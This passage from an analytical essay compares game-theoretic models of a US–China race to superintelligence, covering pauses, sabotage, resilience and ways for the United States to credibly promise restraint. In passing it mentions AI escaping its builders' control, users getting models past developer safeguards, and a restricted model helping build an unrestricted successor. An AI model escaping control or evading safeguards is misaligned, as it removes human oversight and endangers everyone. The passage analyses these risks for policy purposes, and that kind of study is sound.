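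A clear lead can make a moratorium easier to sustain if the laggard fears catastrophe enough. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both pause. If C is 3, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk disaster. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing against a paused leader, so it races. If C is 4, the laggard also prefers to pause, because the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the risk.

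The word "moratorium" is a little misleading here, because a pause is more like a slow and perfectly careful race than a ban. In the first row of the table, a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of beating a rival that races, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. If a state that paused stopped work entirely, it could not beat a racing rival, and its pause would not make the outcome safer. The second column of thresholds would then disappear, leaving only the case for a mutual pause.

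Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, the creation of government AI safety institutes and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence that any government rates the danger highly enough, compared with defeat by a rival, to cross the thresholds in the model.

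### What the models disagree about

The three models differ mainly in how much a state's own restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Tan's race, it does not reduce the risk. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, it removes the extra danger if the rival also holds back, and has no effect otherwise. In the moratorium model, when the rivals are equal and uncertainty is low, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 12 percentage points if the rival also pauses and by about 3 if it races. Even a 3-point reduction can justify pausing if the catastrophe would be bad enough, but its severity is no reason to pause if pausing does not reduce the risk.

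Which model is more convincing depends partly on whether China would in fact slow down, or at least feel less hurried, if the United States did. Someone who is sure it would not will find Tan's model convincing, while someone who thinks each side is racing mainly because the other is will prefer the other models.

None of the three includes sabotage, so they can't show whether threatening it would help. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, discussed the possibility of an attack three months before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM. They start from two beliefs that lead people to favour a race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If both are true, they argue, a rival that expects to lose has strong reason to attack the leading project first.

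A racing state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or believed they could still win. The first condition contradicts one of the beliefs that motivated the race. The second requires secrecy, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. If the third holds, the race is close and the state can't count on winning it. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control, and that even if it stayed under control, it would give its controllers enormous power at home.

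They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, and should agree not to build superintelligence and verify that nobody does. The argument works against someone who holds both beliefs, but not against a government that expects AI to bring gradual economic and military gains and wants to stay ahead for that reason. Their hope for verification also depends on a superintelligence project being easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is doubtful if, as MIRI argued, progress in ordinary programming also helps AI research.

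*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the game includes the risks of misuse, spread and loss of control that build up as AI advances.

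That weakens the case for MAIM. In the earlier inequality, pG < K + (q − r)C, a state that sabotages its rival in any case makes r equal to q, so the threat of punishment has no effect. The attacks might still lower p, the project's chance of success, but the rival would gain no safety by stopping. Root's repeated game also differs from the one by Abraham and colleagues, in which repetition can help. Much depends on whether a state can damage its rival with little harm to itself, and the war games in which teams covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects suggest that players believe it can.

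| Model or argument | What a state can do to its rival | When restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Finish first | Only if the winner shares the prize or pays for the danger |
| Abraham and colleagues | Accelerate | If the danger outweighs the advantage of speed and each trusts the other |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race while the other pauses | If catastrophe is sufficiently worse than defeat |
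| Katzke and Futerman | Race or attack | If each can verify that the other is not racing |
| Root | Sabotage | Perhaps, once the shared risks have grown large enough |

### Resilience as a second strike

If mutual sabotage is the likely result of a race, states might do better to make sabotage fail. Mazarr proposed this in February 2026 as a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would make its AI industry and the rest of its society hard to cripple, by dispersing, hiding and defending facilities, keeping spares and preparing to keep working during disruptions.

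Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a permanent practice. Resilience is meant to substitute for guaranteed retaliation.

This could restore something like a second strike, but its effect depends on what survives. In the earlier game between the United States and China, domination was worth −50 to China, successful sabotage −1 and war −100. If sabotage had a 20 percent chance of starting a war, it was worth about −21 to China, much better than domination. If the United States now protects its data centres so well that sabotage has less than about a 26 percent chance of success, China does better not to attack. But it still expects to be dominated, so it will look for another way out, and the remaining options may be more violent.

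Suppose instead that China hides its missiles better and secures its command systems, so that it would lose only 20 if America built a superintelligence. China would then not risk sabotage even if it were certain to work. In this example, protecting the weaker side's ability to retaliate does more for stability than protecting the leader's computers. An American government that took this idea seriously would have to welcome some Chinese defences, much as Schelling wanted each superpower's missiles to be safe from the other.

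The promise not to attack has a commitment problem, because a government would have the strongest reason to break it if it came to expect that it would soon be at a profound disadvantage. The promise is easy to keep while progress is gradual. Mazarr expects gradual progress, partly because discoveries need testing and new products need factories, and he says most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't foresee such a disadvantage. Resilience reduces the need to rely on the promise, provided both sides have enough of it by the time either one expects to fall that far behind.

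If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, the more serious dangers are a terrorist with an engineered disease, a cyber attack on a power grid or an AI that causes harm on its own. Preparations against these are useful even if no great power ever attacks, an advantage over any strategy built on threats. Yet two states that are each determined not to fall behind will keep developing AI quickly, and spare data centres won't help if doing so risks a catastrophe that neither could survive.

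In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller set out the "AGI Rideout" strategy, which aims to get the United States through the AI race without a strategic disaster and with as many options left as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. The strategy draws on what stabilised the Cold War. It calls for a more resilient AI industry and for ways to counter the new military capabilities that rivals may develop with AI.

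Those counters bring the strategy closer to a true second strike, because keeping submarines hidden would preserve the ability to retaliate. A protected data centre lets a country go on developing AI after an attack, but it doesn't stop an enemy's AI from finding that country's submarines. The United States could also begin work on the counters without any agreement and without trusting China.

However, the strategy lacks a credible American promise not to attack first. China can't easily tell American measures to survive an AI-enabled attack from preparations to launch one and block the response. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 because of the same ambiguity. To reassure China, the United States would have to show that its new defences could not also protect it from retaliation if it attacked first. The strategy also doesn't slow AI development, so the danger of losing control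 of AI remains.

### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, examines how the United States could convince other states beforehand that, if it got powerful AI first and could use it to destroy their independence, it would not. This is the most difficult promise to make believable, but if other states believed it, they would have less reason to launch a preventive attack.

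The report names two obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that an America with overwhelming power would no longer care about penalties that look large today. The "type shift" problem is that a government with peaceful intentions might change them, or lose an election, before it gets that power.

Its appendices model the problem as a game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and state B then decides whether to start a preventive war that costs each side c. If B waits, A gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate B. A gains V from dominating B if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. B loses L if it is dominated, which is more than the c it would lose in a war.

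In one kind of signal, tying hands, A accepts a penalty, m, that it suffers only if it breaks its promise, such as damage to its reputation after a public pledge. An aggressive A then keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V, the value of dominance. If V is 50, a penalty of 40 is too small, because an aggressive A would still gain 10 by breaking its promise. With a penalty of 60, B can safely wait without knowing whether A is aggressive.

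A cannot prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive A gains more from being believed than a restrained A does. Suppose A pays 10 immediately, whatever it does later, and would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained A will pay 10 to avoid losing 20. An aggressive A will pay even more willingly, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50. Any expense large enough to put off the aggressive type would therefore put off the restrained type first. In many other settings, a costly gesture does separate the sincere from the insincere.

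The type shift problem limits even a well-designed penalty. If there is a chance p that A will become aggressive enough to break its promise, B should wait only if

p ≤ c/L.

In the game with China, sabotage lowered China's payoff by about 21 on average and domination lowered it by 50, so China should wait as long as the chance of domination is at most about 42 percent.

China's uncertainty makes the task easier. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI can give any country such an advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 90 percent chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. The product of these is about 50 percent, which in this example is high enough for China to attack. If diplomacy and new safeguards reduce the last figure only to 70 percent, the product falls to 39 percent and China waits. The United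 States therefore does not have to convince China that it is harmless. This seems to be the best argument for the strategy, though it also means that a breakthrough that removed China's doubts could undo years of reassurance.

The report suggests some modest first steps. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger say before a first strike, although the wording would need care. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces for more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might last only a few hours and involve no soldiers.

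More ambitiously, the United States could build only AI systems that are unable or unwilling to help subjugate another country. B would then not have to trust A's intentions. But users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and a system that refused to help subjugate a country might help build a successor that would. Other states would also have to be sure the United States had no secret model without the safeguard. An obedient AI doing ordinary scientific research might produce the dangerous weapons anyway.

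An escrow could provide a penalty that doesn't depend on reputation. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This comes closest to replacing a second strike, because the host could punish the United States after the attack. It also resembles MAIM's advice to leave data centres vulnerable, except that everyone would have agreed on the target and the offence. But the chips would have to be worth at least as much to the United States as dominance, and a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might be able to take them back by force.

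An even more speculative idea is to have important American assets shut down automatically if sensors detect an American first strike. The Soviet Dead Hand, by contrast, would have punished the enemy. A false alarm would be less dangerous to the world than one in the Soviet system, but it would be very expensive for the United States, and a rival would have an obvious reason to cause one. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that such measures are far from anything an American government would currently consider.

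Most of these measures do not improve B's ability to retaliate, so B depends on a promise that A would be strong enough to break. Resilience would make B less dependent on that promise. If B's defences cut the value to A of dominating B from 50 to 10, a penalty of 10 is enough to make the promise believable. If they also cut B's loss from domination from 50 to 25, B can tolerate an 83 percent chance of a broken promise instead of 42 percent. Combining resilience with these measures works only if the United States is willing to let its rivals remain hard to dominate. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats deliberately preserving a balance of power as a separate strategy.
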